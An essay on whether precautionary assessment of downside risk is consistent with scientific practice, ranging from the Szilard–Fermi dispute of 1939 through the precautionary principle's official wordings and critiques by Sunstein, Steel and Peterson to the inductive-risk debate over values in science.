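# Whether precautionary assessment of downside risk is consistent with scientific practice

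## What precautionary assessment is and why it is called unscientific

Precautionary assessment is a systematic search for the serious harms an activity might cause, so that people can act before anyone has proved those harms. It covers downside risk, which is the bad part of the range of possible outcomes, described by its severity and likelihood. Regulators use it for chemicals, pesticides and food additives, and its defenders cite nuclear safety as a precedent. Its critics call it unscientific. Physicists arguing in New York in early 1939 had already taken both sides of this dispute.

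### Two ways of being conservative

In January 1939 the Hungarian physicist Leo Szilard heard that Otto Hahn in Germany had split the uranium nucleus. Szilard had spent five years looking for an element that could sustain a chain reaction, in which each splitting nucleus releases neutrons that split others. He had just given up, and in December had asked the British Admiralty to withdraw his patent on the idea. But if splitting uranium released enough neutrons, a chain reaction was possible, and perhaps a bomb. Szilard wanted physicists to keep any such finding from Germany, so he asked Isidor Rabi, a professor at Columbia University, to suggest this to Enrico Fermi, the leading nuclear physicist there.

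Szilard described what followed in taped interviews that appear in *The Intellectual Migration*. Rabi reported that Fermi's answer was "Nuts!", and he and Szilard went to ask Fermi what he meant. Fermi said there was a remote possibility that uranium gave off neutrons and that a chain reaction could follow. Rabi asked what he meant by remote, and Fermi said ten per cent. Rabi replied that ten per cent was not remote if they might die of it, and that he would get excited if a doctor gave him those odds of dying from pneumonia. Szilard thought the division between him and Fermi began that day. Both wanted to be conservative, but Fermi took that to mean playing the possibility down, while Szilard took it to mean assuming the worst and preparing for it.

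Szilard recalled this quarrel after events had favoured him, which is a reason to treat his version of the dialogue with caution. Fermi also had grounds for his view. The historian Spencer Weart, in *Scientists with a secret* (1976), cites an account in which Fermi calculated how large a hole a kilogram of exploding uranium would make in Manhattan. Fermi soon concluded that such an explosion would never happen, because a split nucleus seemed unlikely to release enough neutrons. In Szilard's account, nobody in the room disputed the ten per cent figure, only what to do about it. Nina Byers (2002), in *Fermi and Szilard*, quotes Szilard as saying that he and Fermi rarely disagreed on scientific matters, but disagreed from the start about "principles of action" as war approached.

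The search for the neutrons was cheap. Szilard borrowed $2,000, rented a gram of radium, and on 3 March 1939 he and Walter Zinn saw them in a single afternoon. Fermi's group also found them, by a different method. Fermi considered publication basic to scientific morality, but Szilard and Edward Teller opposed publishing and outnumbered him, so he agreed to ask the *Physical Review* to hold the papers. Then Frédéric Joliot's team in Paris published the same discovery and declined to hold back further results. The French doubted that every laboratory would keep to an agreement to withhold results, feared losing priority and the money that came with it, and thought a bomb was many years off. The Columbia physicists then gave up the delay and published. In April the French published an estimate of three to four neutrons per fission, and by Weart's account that paper set off official research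 programmes in Britain, Germany and perhaps the Soviet Union.

The argument resumed a year later, after Fermi and Herbert Anderson found that carbon absorbs very few neutrons, which meant that graphite could be used in a reactor. Szilard suggested keeping the measurement secret. Fermi lost his temper, but George Pegram, the head of the department, sided with Szilard this time. German physicists later got the same measurement wrong, abandoned carbon, and relied on deuterium for their reactor work, but never had enough of it. Weart thinks that publishing the figure might conceivably have changed the course of the war. *New report* (Rob Bensinger, 2015), however, summarises a case study in which Katja Grace concludes that Szilard's efforts probably slowed the German project, but that the project fell far behind for unrelated reasons, so the delay may not have mattered much.

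Fermi, Joliot and Niels Bohr were also partly right. They all doubted that anyone would soon build a bomb, and they were correct about the bomb physicists then had in mind, a mass of many tons of natural uranium. Szilard also could not work out which precaution to take just by assuming the worst. He pressed for secrecy, but he also pressed the American government to speed up the work, through the letter to President Roosevelt that Albert Einstein signed in August 1939.

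### Risk, error and the division of labour

The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles* distinguishes risk, uncertainty and ignorance. People face *risk* when they know the possible outcomes and can put a probability on each. They face *uncertainty* when they know the outcomes but have no probabilities, or only vague ones, and *ignorance* when they do not know all the outcomes. The phrase "downside risk" uses the looser everyday sense of "risk", which covers all three. Fermi's ten per cent had the form of a risk, but he produced the figure on the spot when Rabi pushed him, so uncertainty describes his position better. Fermi and Szilard also faced ignorance, because neither had thought of a possibility that Louis Turner of Princeton raised in a letter to Szilard in May 1940. Turner wrote that a uranium reactor would create a new element, which might itself undergo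 fission. That element was plutonium, which was later used in the Nagasaki bomb.

A *false positive* is accepting a hazard that does not exist, and a *false negative* is missing one that does. Antivirus software makes the first mistake when it blocks a harmless program and the second when it lets a malicious one through. With a fixed amount of evidence, guarding harder against one usually means committing more of the other. Researchers ordinarily guard more against false positives. They start from the null hypothesis that two things are unconnected and reject it only on strong evidence, because other people will build on whatever they accept. Missing a connection slows science down, but someone may find it later. When a regulator wrongly clears a chemical, people breathe or eat it in the meantime. For the physicists of 1939, a false positive would have meant delayed papers and lost credit,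 while a false negative might have helped Germany build a bomb. Philosophers call the chance of making either mistake on incomplete evidence *inductive risk*.

The last two terms are *risk assessment*, in which scientists identify what could go wrong and estimate how bad and how likely it is, and *risk management*, in which someone decides what to do about it. On the textbook view, assessment should be as free of values as possible. Values enter at the management stage, often through cost-benefit analysis, which puts a price on each outcome, weights it by its probability and adds up the results. This procedure needs probabilities, so it is of little use under real uncertainty. Fermi's estimate of ten per cent was risk assessment, but calling that chance "remote", the word Rabi attacked, was already risk management because it implied that ten per cent was small enough to ignore.

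### The official wordings

Precautionary assessment is a kind of inquiry, whereas the precautionary principle is a family of rules about action. These rules all hold that a lack of scientific certainty is no reason to delay measures against serious threats. A person can carry out the inquiry and reject the rules, but critics usually have the rules in mind, and the differences in how the rules are worded matter.

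The most quoted statement of the precautionary principle is Principle 15 of the United Nations' *Rio Declaration on Environment and Development* (1992). Where there is a threat of serious or irreversible damage, states may not use a lack of full scientific certainty as a reason to postpone cost-effective measures to prevent environmental degradation. This rule is modest because it removes only one excuse for delay. A government that delays because of cost does not break it.

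In January 1998 the Science and Environmental Health Network (SEHN) brought together 32 scientists, lawyers, treaty negotiators and activists at Wingspread, the headquarters of the Johnson Foundation. Their statement, in SEHN's *Wingspread Conference on the Precautionary Principle* (1998), is much stronger. It calls for precautionary measures against any threat of harm to health or the environment, with no requirement that the harm be serious or irreversible, even if science has not fully established some of the causes and effects. It shifts the burden of proof from the public to the proponent of an activity. The process must be open and democratic, and must examine every alternative, including not going ahead. The statement has no clause about cost. Its signatories thought that existing risk assessment gave new products the benefit of the doubt.

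The European Commission's *Communication from the Commission on the precautionary principle* (2000) is the most detailed of these texts, partly because the Commission worried that governments would use precaution as a disguise for trade protection. Before anyone invokes the principle, someone must have identified a potentially dangerous effect, and scientists must have evaluated it as completely as they can and found that the data do not settle the risk. Measures should then be:

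- proportional to the level of protection the authorities have chosen, without aiming at zero risk;
- non-discriminatory, so that comparable situations get comparable treatment;
- consistent with measures already in force in similar areas where the data are complete;
- based on an examination of the costs and benefits of acting and of not acting, including costs and benefits that are not economic;
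- subject to review as new scientific data come in;
- capable of assigning responsibility for producing the missing evidence.

The Commission's position on the burden of proof is between those of Rio and Wingspread. Companies must already show that drugs, pesticides and food additives are safe before selling them, and the authorities may put the same burden on other producers, but only in particular cases. Doing nothing or funding more research can be a legitimate response.

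The European Commission also insists that the principle belongs to risk management and is distinct from the caution scientists exercise in their own assessments. The separation is less clear in practice. For example, the Commission leaves to scientists the safety factors that toxicologists use to set an acceptable human dose well below the dose that animals tolerated, and the rule of keeping certain contaminants "as low as reasonably achievable". Both favour safety before any official has made a decision, and some of the criticism of precaution starts from this point.

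### Three charges

The word "unscientific" covers at least three complaints about precaution: that it biases people's beliefs, that it leads them to act without proof, and that it makes them consider scenarios no one can test. One of these complaints can apply to a person when another does not. For example, Rabi accepted Fermi's estimate of ten per cent without changing it, so he did not bias his beliefs, but he still thought ten per cent was enough to worry about.

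The complaint about belief is that someone whose job is to find harms will find them, and will tend to give evidence of danger more weight than equally good evidence of safety. Some defenders of precaution have recommended this, including the philosopher Hans Jonas, whose "heuristic of fear" gives pessimistic forecasts more weight than optimistic ones. Harris and Holm objected, in a 2002 paper discussed in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, that a rule that discounts evidence on only one side will distort people's beliefs about the world over time and may do more harm than it prevents. The distortion can also grow within a single calculation. If a risk estimate is the product of five quantities and a cautious analyst doubles each one, the result is 32 times too high, even though each step looked reasonable. Later readers see only the final number and mistake it for a scientific finding.

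This complaint now has official backing in the United States. *Restoring Gold Standard Science*, an executive order President Trump issued in May 2025, tells federal agencies to rely on "highly unlikely and overly precautionary assumptions and scenarios" only where the law requires it or they are otherwise pertinent to the agency's action. One of its examples is a National Marine Fisheries Service opinion based on a worst-case projection for the North Atlantic right whale. According to the order, the agency itself believed the projection was "very likely" wrong, and a federal appeals court overturned the opinion because the agency's decision to seek out the worst case had skewed its approach to the evidence. If this account is right, the agency went beyond preparing for a bad outcome and reported as its scientific opinion something it did not think was true.

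Acting without proof is a different fault, which even a person with perfectly calibrated beliefs could commit. Critics argue that the scientific demand for strong evidence protects people as well as keeping errors out of journals. Almost any new product might do some harm that nobody has yet detected. If suspicion is enough to justify restrictions, anyone who can voice one can veto a product, including a frightened public or a competitor who wants protection from imports. Blocking products also does harm that is hard to see, since many of the inventions that made life safer carried risks of their own when they were new. Putting the burden of proof on the proponent makes this worse if proof means showing that a harm will never occur, because no experiment can show that. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein has taken the argument furthest. He points out that regulation can also cause harm, so a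 principle that forbids every step with a possible harm forbids both regulating and not regulating, and gives no guidance. Scientists ordinarily settle such questions with evidence, and critics see the precautionary principle as a way of not waiting for it.

Critics also complain that precautionary hypotheses are often hard to test. Trump's order lists "structured for falsifiability of hypotheses" among the marks of good science, meaning that some possible observation would count against the claim. Szilard's claim about neutrons met this standard, because it could be tested in an afternoon with a gram of radium. He had no such test for his fear that open publication would enable Germany to build a bomb, and historians still cannot say how much the secrecy achieved. Many catastrophes that worry precautionary assessors have never happened, and nobody may cause one as an experiment. A long period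 without an accident does not refute the assessor, who can say that the accident is rare or has not happened yet. Precaution can even keep people from getting the evidence that would have settled the matter, because when they act on a warning and no disaster follows, they cannot tell from the outcome whether the warning saved them or was baseless.

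## Which possible harms deserve an assessment

Nobody can assess every conceivable harm from an act. Sandin, Peterson and colleagues (2002), in *Five charges against the precautionary principle*, imagine someone who takes a day off work and, through a chain of accidents, starts a world war. Nobody can rule this out, but the same is true of going to work. A precautionary assessor therefore has to decide which possible harms to examine before estimating anything. The complaint that precaution makes people consider scenarios no one can test is mostly about this step.

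### Why mere possibility is not enough

The philosopher Neil Manson considered a rule that doesn't filter out any possible catastrophe. Under this "catastrophe principle," as he called it, people should take precautions whenever an activity might, for all anyone knows, cause a catastrophe. Turner and Hartzell (2004) explain in *The Lack of Clarity in the Precautionary Principle* that his objection copies an old reply to Pascal's wager. Pascal held that the mere possibility of eternal punishment is reason enough to believe in God. His critics answered that God might equally well punish people who believe for that reason and reward those who follow the evidence. Similarly, any precaution might itself lead to a catastrophe, so the principle gives as much reason to avoid the precaution as to take it.

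Epidemiologists have looked for a link between the measles, mumps and rubella vaccine and autism and found none. Campaigners against the vaccine rely on mere possibility when they point out that scientists cannot prove it never contributes to autism, since scientists cannot prove this about ice cream either. It is no less plausible that the vaccine protects against autism. This suggests that a possible harm deserves an assessment only if evidence for that particular harm makes it more credible than rival suppositions that would favour the opposite action.

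### Sunstein's paralysis objection

Sunstein's objection is harder to answer, because he already allows for a filter. In *The Paralyzing Principle* (2002), he objects to a strong version of the precautionary principle, under which governments must regulate any possible risk to health, safety or the environment, even on speculative evidence and at high cost. He does not object to weak versions such as Rio's. He grants that "possible" has to mean at least slightly plausible to scientists, but he thinks most decisions have plausible harms on both sides, so the strong version still forbids every option.

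Regulation can cause harm in several ways. Slow drug approval protects patients from badly tested drugs but also keeps them from getting good ones. A country that bans nuclear power will probably burn more coal. Regulation also costs money, and poorer people tend to be less healthy. Sunstein cites estimates of one extra death for every $7 million to $50 million of regulatory spending, though he says researchers dispute both the figures and the mechanism.

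In his figures for arsenic in American drinking water, for example, an official could find plausible deaths under either the old limit or the proposed one. In the worst case, the old limit of 50 parts per billion might have killed more than 100 people a year. The proposed limit of 10 would cost over $200 million a year and might save as few as six. That spending would kill about 29 people a year if every $7 million spent causes one death, or four if it takes $50 million. The Environmental Protection Agency also worried that the cost would lead households to switch to private wells, which have high levels of contamination.

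Sunstein argues that people think the precautionary principle tells them what to do because they consider only some of the effects. They notice new risks more than familiar ones and losses more than forgone gains, and they notice whatever has been in the news. During the sniper attacks around Washington in October 2002, some people took precautions that involved extra driving, which probably put them in more danger. If he is right, an assessor without an explicit filter will select whichever harms seem most vivid.

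The economist Alan Randall, cited in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, replies that Sunstein assumes the risks of acting and of not acting are usually about equal, when in many historical cases they were not. This is a fair point about how often paralysis would occur. However, someone has to compare the risks to find out whether they are equal, and the strong version of the precautionary principle does not require any comparison.

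### Cut-offs and consistency

Sandin and his co-authors think this kind of criticism is aimed at a rule that nobody has adopted. The Swedish fishermen's association, for instance, told its government that the precautionary principle would end all fishing. Sandin and colleagues found no authoritative version of the principle that demands precautions without some evidence of a hazard. One of the two ways they suggest to make this requirement explicit is to state an evidential threshold, as a Swedish chemicals law of 1985 did when it required a "reasonable scientific foundation".

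The other is a *de minimis* rule, a probability below which a regulator ignores a risk. The US Food and Drug Administration turned to this idea in the early 1980s to get around the Delaney Amendment, a law that banned every food additive that causes cancer, however slight the risk. Sandin and colleagues describe a hypothetical additive, R&D Orange No. 17, that gives one person in 10<sup>19</sup> cancer over a 70-year life. If all eight billion people alive ate it for life, the expected number of cancers would be less than one billionth. A regulator can apply the rule without knowing the exact probability, by judging whether it is below the threshold.

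They recommend applying the precautionary principle to the precautions as well, to deal with harms on both sides. They also argue that the problem comes from defining the decision too narrowly. Cost-benefit analysis will also go wrong if an official considers pesticides but not crop failure.

In *Philosophy and the Precautionary Principle*, the philosopher Steel finds these replies inadequate. A cut-off removes weak threats, but if the side effects of a precaution also clear it, the rule recommends both for and against the same measure. This can happen however broadly the official defines the decision. Steel instead treats the principle as a template with three adjustable parts: how bad the harm must be, how strong the evidence must be, and what precaution follows. Filling in the template gives one "version" of the principle, and he places two constraints on its use. *Consistency* means that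 the version used to justify a precaution must not also recommend against it. *Efficiency* means choosing the least costly of the precautions that meet the consistency requirement.

*Is the Precautionary Principle Really Incoherent?* (Boyer-Kassem, 2017) quotes a version of the principle from Steel's book: if there is a scientifically plausible mechanism by which an activity can lead to catastrophe, phase out or significantly restrict the activity. Applied to nuclear power, this version might recommend closing the plants. But if coal would replace them, there is also a plausible mechanism by which closing them can lead to catastrophic warming, so the same version recommends against closing them and fails the consistency test. The assessor then has to require stronger evidence or choose a milder remedy, such as stricter safety rules for plants that stay open. Steel first fixes the level of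 safety, then uses the weakest evidence requirement that gives consistent advice.

This answers the charge of self-contradiction, but it means the principle cannot justify a measure that no version of it can consistently recommend. Steel accepts this limit. The consistency test also depends on how well the assessor has looked for side effects. An assessor who overlooks coal will conclude that closing the plants passes the test. So assessors have to search as thoroughly for harms from the precaution as for harms from the activity, and hold both to the same standard of plausibility.

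### Peterson's proof of incoherence

Martin Peterson, one of the co-authors of *Five charges*, later became a leading critic of the principle. Peterson (2006), in *The Precautionary Principle Is Incoherent*, proved two theorems to show that no version of it can serve as a rule for decisions that may have fatal outcomes. His claim is that the principle conflicts with other requirements of rational choice, which is different from Sunstein's claim that it conflicts with itself. Peterson (2007), in *The precautionary principle should not be used as a basis for decision-making*, gives the premises in plain language:

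- **Precaution.** If one act is more likely than another to have a fatal outcome, and the fatal outcomes are equally bad, prefer the other act.
- **Dominance.** If one act turns out at least as well as another whatever happens, and better in some circumstances, prefer it.
- **Total order.** Any two acts can be ranked, and the rankings do not run in circles.
- **Archimedes.** If a non-fatal outcome becomes more likely relative to a better non-fatal one, some reduction in the chance of a fatal outcome exactly makes up for it.

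"Fatal" here means bad enough to call for precaution. In the more refined 2006 version, precaution applies only when the fatal outcomes have more than a negligible probability and one is sufficiently more likely than the other.

An example that Boyer-Kassem adapts from Steel shows how precaution can conflict with judging gambles by their average payoff. One gamble pays +10, +5, −5 or −10, each with a probability of 25 per cent. A second has the same payoffs, with probabilities of 15, 35, 35 and 15 per cent. Both average zero, so someone who goes by the average will be indifferent between them. But if −10 counts as fatal, the precaution premise requires that person to prefer the second gamble, because its chance of a fatal outcome is 15 per cent instead of 25. That preference contradicts their indifference. Peterson's proof uses rough comparisons of likelihood instead of numbers. He rejects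 the precaution premise because he considers the other premises more fundamental.

Boyer-Kassem makes three objections. One is that the theorem assumes the decision-maker can list the possible outcomes, but many people think precaution matters most when nobody can. Another is that the Archimedean premise assumes what believers in precaution deny, since they think some outcomes are so bad that no ordinary gain makes up for a higher chance of them.

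The third objection is that Peterson's formal version of precaution ranks acts only by the probability of each act's most likely fatal scenario. Boyer-Kassem imagines a leaking nuclear plant and two ways of repairing it. Suppose, for illustration, that the first method kills the repair team in five different scenarios, each with a probability of about 10 per cent, and that the second kills them in one scenario with a probability of 20 per cent. Peterson's formula favours the first method because 10 is less than 20, although the total risk of death is about 50 per cent with the first method and 20 per cent with the second.

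The most recent contribution, Stewart's *Deep Uncertainty and Incommensurability* (2025), strengthens Peterson's side. Stewart drops dominance and total order, and allows for outcomes that nobody can compare. He also weakens the Archimedean premise, which now requires only that in at least one pair of options, the one sufficiently more likely to end in catastrophe is still acceptable. The contradiction still follows from these weaker assumptions. His precaution premise covers only acts with a single catastrophic outcome, which seems to avoid the problem of the leaking plant. He does not fully answer the first objection, but he doubts that the principle has any interesting use when nobody can specify the outcomes even roughly.

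With premises this weak, the result is close to common sense. A rule against ever accepting a noticeably higher chance of catastrophe is incompatible with sometimes accepting one, as people do. In March 2006, six healthy volunteers in London became critically ill after taking an experimental antibody called TGN1412. Peterson thinks that trials should still continue because their benefits outweigh such accidents. He also thinks it would have been reasonable to assume that the drug was dangerous until there was good evidence of its safety, which would have been a reason not to dose all six at almost the same time. His theorem therefore counts against letting the chance of catastrophe override everything else, but he does not object to looking for catastrophes. Stewart likewise explores using precaution as a second step, applying a cautious rule only to the options that come out best on at least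 one reasonable set of probabilities and values.

### Choosing by the worst case

Some philosophers have tried to make the precautionary principle precise with a rule called *maximin*, under which one chooses the option whose worst outcome is least bad. Applying the rule requires ranking the outcomes but not knowing their probabilities. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy shows what is wrong with the rule in a small table, where higher numbers are better.

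| | Scenario 1 | Scenario 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Option A | 7 | 6 |
| Option B | 15 | 5 |

The worst result for A is 6 and the worst for B is 5, so the maximin rule selects A. Choosing A gives up a possible gain of eight points to avoid a possible loss of one. If Scenario 1 has a probability of 99 per cent, the average result is 6.99 for A and 14.90 for B. A has the better average only if the probability of Scenario 2 is above eight in nine. Maximin selects A regardless, because it compares only the worst outcomes and ignores probabilities. Choosing A would make sense if a result of 5 were terrible and a result of 6 were not, for example if a person needed 6 to survive.

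Cautious rules can also conflict with each other. In another of the encyclopedia's examples, a lake seems to be dying and someone proposes adding iron acetate. Scientists disagree about whether the treatment will save the lake, the lake will recover either way, or it will die either way. The death of the lake counts as −12 and the treatment's harm to land animals as −5. In these three cases, treating the lake gives −5, −5 and −17, and doing nothing gives −12, 0 and −12. Under maximin, the right choice is to do nothing. Another rule, minimax regret, minimises the largest shortfall from the best choice available in each case. That shortfall is 5 with treatment and 7 without, so under this rule the right choice is to treat the lake. Both rules have defenders who call them precautionary.

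In a 2006 paper, the philosopher Stephen Gardiner draws on John Rawls to defend a limited use of maximin. He proposes that people should choose by the worst case only when four conditions hold: they have no reliable probabilities; they care relatively little about gains above the minimum that maximin guarantees; the options that maximin rejects have unacceptable outcomes; and the outcomes considered are in some adequate sense "realistic". His everyday example is buying insurance. The choice in the table above does not meet the second condition for anyone who wants the extra eight points.

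Steel objects that these conditions make the decision too easy. If a precaution costs little and is sure to prevent a possible catastrophe, many other rules will recommend it, and real disputes over regulation seldom look like this. I think Steel is right, though it may still be useful to know which cases are easy. The filter also still has to be worked out, because Gardiner's fourth condition requires some way to tell which outcomes are realistic.

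### Tests of plausibility

In 2003, the philosopher of science David Resnik proposed that people should take reasonable measures against threats that are both serious and plausible, where a plausible threat is one with scientific arguments behind it. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, these arguments can appeal to whether the hypothesis fits with what scientists already know, whether it would explain anything, whether it has analogies or precedents, and whether it is precise and simple. These are ordinary ways of judging a hypothesis before anyone has tested it, so using them to decide which possible harms to assess is consistent with scientific practice.

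Resnik also insists that plausible does not mean probable, since a person can find a threat plausible while thinking it almost impossible. The distinction lets an assessor start work without a probability, which is useful because a lack of probabilities is often the reason for the assessment. But it also means that plausibility alone does not justify an expensive response. A *de minimis* rule could help by removing threats that make scientific sense but whose probability is clearly tiny.

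Resnik's criteria do not set how much support is enough, which Turner and Hartzell call the threshold problem. If the slightest indication counts as a threat, every risky activity qualifies. But if the assessor requires a lot of evidence, the precautionary principle no longer applies to the uncertain cases it was meant for. The criteria help people see what to argue about, but two careful scientists could use them and still disagree.

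Nanotechnology provides two cases that differ enough that this does not matter much. In 2007, the philosophers John Weckert and James Moor compared two fears about it. One was that inhaling nanoparticles, which are measured in billionths of a metre, might harm people. The other was "grey goo", in which tiny robots copy themselves using the material around them until they have consumed the environment.

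Weckert and Moor thought that the first fear deserved further testing. It has a good precedent in asbestos, whose tiny fibres cause lung disease when inhaled. It is also precise enough for researchers to ask which particles damage which tissue, and at what dose. There was evidence against it, since people breathe in nanoparticles all the time without apparent harm. Weckert and Moor did not think anyone could yet call the harm probable, so the case fits the situation Resnik had in mind.

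Weckert and Moor questioned whether grey goo was a credible threat, because there were serious doubts that the self-replication it requires is possible. Bacteria give the idea a little support, since they are tiny and copy themselves. But grey goo would have to feed on almost anything and outgrow all its competitors, and no known organism does that. Weckert and Moor also set the hypothesis aside because such self-replicating robots were a remote prospect. That is at least partly a judgment of probability, so Resnik's distinction is harder to maintain in practice than in theory.

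### Testing a scenario in parts

Without releasing any self-copying robots, scientists can examine the steps a grey goo scenario depends on: whether such machines can be built, what they would run on, and how fast they could spread. If every step is necessary, the scenario cannot be more probable than its least probable step, so one well-established obstacle is enough to dismiss that route to disaster. Multiplying the steps' probabilities is less reliable, because the steps may not be independent. Five independent steps with a probability of one in ten each give one in 100,000, but if a single engineering breakthrough would make all five likely, the figure could be close to one in ten.

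Szilard and Fermi used neutron measurements to examine whether an atomic bomb was possible. The worst case as a whole was speculative, but several parts of it could be tested with ordinary laboratory experiments. This example is a good answer to critics who dismiss a scenario just because nobody can test all of it at once.

Ruling out one route to a disaster with this method does not rule out the others. Fermi and Bohr were right about natural uranium, but plutonium still led to a bomb. Laboratory work also cannot settle questions that depend on what people will do, such as those raised by Szilard's fears about publication.

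Something can be unsafe even when each of its parts looks safe. British regulators who investigated the TGN1412 trial blamed an unprecedented biological action of the drug, not errors by the companies involved. Independent researchers thought better precautions were available, but Peterson concludes that nobody can foresee every adverse reaction to a new drug without giving it to people.

The filter also cannot identify harms that nobody has thought of. Boyer-Kassem cites three examples from the literature on precaution: chlorofluorocarbon damage to the ozone layer, the link between mad cow disease and a fatal human brain disease, and hormone-disrupting chemicals. An assessor who had never imagined these effects could not have tested whether they were plausible.

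## How much evidence is enough, and whether values may set the bar

Assessors consider a possible harm if it is plausible, but plausibility alone is not enough to decide whether to ban a chemical or close a plant. That decision requires someone to set an evidential threshold, the strength of evidence they need before they accept a claim or act on it. People who call precaution unscientific tend to assume that science already has such a threshold and that cautious regulators lower it for political reasons. Philosophers have argued since the late 1940s about whether scientists can set a threshold at all without making a moral judgment.

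### Rudner's argument

The best-known case that they cannot is Richard Rudner's *The Scientist qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments* (1953). Earlier critics had pointed out that scientists choose which problems to study and bring their prejudices to work. Rudner thought these points were too weak. A defender could reply that choosing a problem comes before the science starts, and that a perfect scientist would leave the prejudices at home. He wanted an argument that would hold even for the perfect scientist:

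1. Accepting and rejecting hypotheses is part of a scientist's job.
2. Evidence never completely verifies a hypothesis.
3. A scientist who accepts a hypothesis must therefore decide that the evidence for it is strong enough.
4. How strong is strong enough depends on how bad, in the moral sense, a mistake would be.
5. So making moral value judgments is part of a scientist's job.

His examples come from industrial quality control. A scientist who certifies that a drug does not contain a lethal amount of a poison should be surer than one who certifies a batch of belt buckles as free of defects, because a mistake about the drug could kill people.

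In statistics, researchers make the same decision when they choose a significance level, which is the probability of reporting an effect when there is none. Suppose 25 of 100 rats that eat a chemical develop tumours, compared with 15 of 100 that do not eat it. If the chemical is harmless, chance will produce an excess at least this large about 4 per cent of the time. From the same data, a researcher using the customary 5 per cent level will report that the chemical causes tumours, and one using a 1 per cent level will not.

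Rudner argued against the *value-free ideal*, the view that moral and social values should play no part in judging whether evidence supports a hypothesis. If he is right, a regulator who asks for less evidence when the hazard is more serious does openly what scientists do anyway. He also wondered how high a probability the Manhattan Project's scientists had required, before the first atomic explosion, that it would not start an uncontrollable chain reaction, and whether they had ever asked themselves the question in those terms.

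### Jeffrey's and Levi's replies

Richard Jeffrey (1956), in *Valuation and Acceptance of Scientific Hypotheses*, agreed that accepting a hypothesis would require a value judgment, and concluded that scientists should not accept any. He imagined tests suggesting that a batch of polio vaccine contains no live virus. The evidence might be good enough for a vet who wants to inoculate a monkey but too weak for a doctor who wants to inoculate a child. If the scientist accepts or rejects the hypothesis once and for all, at least one of them may get the wrong answer. A bar high enough for the child would be too high for the monkey. He thought the scientist should give both of them the same probability and let each decide. Jeffrey also thought it meaningless to speak of *the* consequence of a mistake about a law of physics, because people use such laws for countless purposes.

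Rudner anticipated this reply. He argued that a scientist who reports a probability of 90 per cent has also accepted a hypothesis, that the probability is 90 per cent. Jeffrey answered that scientists should not accept hypotheses about probabilities either. Critics think this leads to an endless series of probabilities of probabilities. Jeffrey's defenders reply that the series is short in practice. They say that confidence in a result depends on the assumptions of the statistical test, then on whether the pathologists read the slides correctly and the two groups of rats were comparable, and that researchers then make a rough estimate and stop. This is a fair description of laboratory work, but it is hard to distinguish leaving an estimate unquestioned from accepting it.

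Jeffrey also admitted that there was no satisfactory theory of how evidence determines a probability, and that physics textbooks state Maxwell's equations as laws without attaching a probability to them. The philosopher Sven Ove Hansson (2007) extends this last point in *Values in pure and applied science*, arguing that people cannot keep every belief open. A mother fully believes that the child she is raising is the one she gave birth to, despite the slight chance that the hospital swapped babies. Scientists also have to treat a great deal as settled, since they rely on theory even to take a measurement.

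The philosopher Isaac Levi kept the idea that scientists accept hypotheses but denied that accepting one means acting on it. *On the Seriousness of Mistakes* (1962) took issue with philosophers who thought that statistics supported this "behavioral" sense of acceptance. In his view, a scientist can decide what to believe without having any particular action in mind. She still has to choose how cautious to be, but the significance level then measures her caution in seeking the truth, not her concern for the public. If the result is not significant, she suspends judgment, so she has not made a mistake even if she missed a real effect.

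The discovery of the Higgs boson in 2012 fits this description. Physicists required a signal so strong that chance alone would produce it about once in 3.5 million tries. They set the threshold that high because they had searched across many possible masses, which made a false signal more likely, and because they wanted a margin for errors in their statistical models. They could justify the threshold without considering anyone's health or income.

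Toxicology is a harder case for Levi. If a chemical stays on the market until someone shows that it is harmful, a scientist who suspends judgment has the same effect on the public as one who declares it safe. Levi could reply that the regulators are at fault for treating an open question as closed. That is a good answer if the regulators know how open the question is.

### Dioxin and the rat livers

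In *Inductive Risk and Values in Science* (2000), Heather Douglas argues that scientists take on inductive risk before they have a conclusion or a probability to report, when they choose their methods, classify their data and interpret the results. Her case is research on whether dioxins, a group of toxic pollutants, cause cancer in laboratory rats.

Setting the significance level is a methodological choice. A strict level makes researchers more likely to miss real effects, which can harm public health, while a loose one makes false alarms more likely, which can impose unnecessary costs on industry. Researchers could reduce both errors by using more animals, but a two-year cancer study of only 200 rats costs about $3 million. Experimenters usually space their doses a factor of ten apart, so if they miss a real effect at one dose, the level they call safe may be at least ten times too high.

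The data proved harder to classify than expected. In 1978 Richard Kociba and other toxicologists at Dow Chemical published a study that became central to American limits on dioxin. Pathologists examined the same liver slides from its female rats at least three times, for the original study, for the Environmental Protection Agency in 1980, and for the paper industry in 1990, and counted different numbers of tumours each time. The seven pathologists on the 1990 panel could not agree even with a new classification system, so they voted and counted four votes as a consensus. Maine relaxed its regulation after that review.

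The more borderline growths a pathologist classifies as cancerous rather than harmless, the more dangerous dioxin will look. Hiding which group each slide came from would help little here, because most of the borderline growths were on slides from the two higher doses, which pathologists could recognise by the visible liver poisoning. Douglas concludes that pathologists who can foresee the consequences of an error should weigh them, but she offers no evidence that concern for industry or for public health influenced any particular count.

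The interpretation of the results depended on whether there is a dose below which dioxin does not cause cancer. The rats on the lowest dose had no more tumours than the untreated ones, which suggests that there is. Nearly all the cancerous livers at the higher doses also showed acute poisoning, so the tumours may have come from the liver's attempts to replace dead cells. If so, a dose too low to poison the liver should be safe. But there were only 50 female rats at each dose, too few to reveal one extra cancer per hundred animals. Regulators already assumed that chemicals that damage DNA, like radiation, have no safe dose, but dioxin seems to promote cancers without causing the first mutation. Countries that assumed a safe dose set limits about 100 times higher than those that did not.

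A defender of Jeffrey can reply that the pathologists could have avoided the choice by reporting two counts, one including every borderline growth and one including none, and letting regulators work with the range. This is a good solution for the slides but less practical for a whole study, because ten independent yes-or-no choices give 1,024 combinations, and someone has to decide which are worth reporting.

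Douglas sees little need for values where an error is unlikely to hurt anyone, as with the coherence of atom beams, or where there is almost no chance of being wrong. She also insists that "I want X to be true, therefore X is true" is as bad an argument in science as anywhere else. In her account, values help decide how much evidence to ask for but never count as evidence themselves.

### The state of the dispute

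Most specialists now side with Rudner and Douglas. Matthew Brown, in *For Values in Science*, describes a near consensus among philosophers working on the subject that the value-free ideal is untenable. He adds that defences of the ideal still appear regularly, but argues that the recent ones generally fail. Philippe Stamenkovic (2023), in *Remarks on Hansson's model of value-dependent scientific corpus*, notes that the philosophers Holman and Wilholt consider the old debate over and think the problem now is how to tell legitimate uses of values in science from illegitimate ones.

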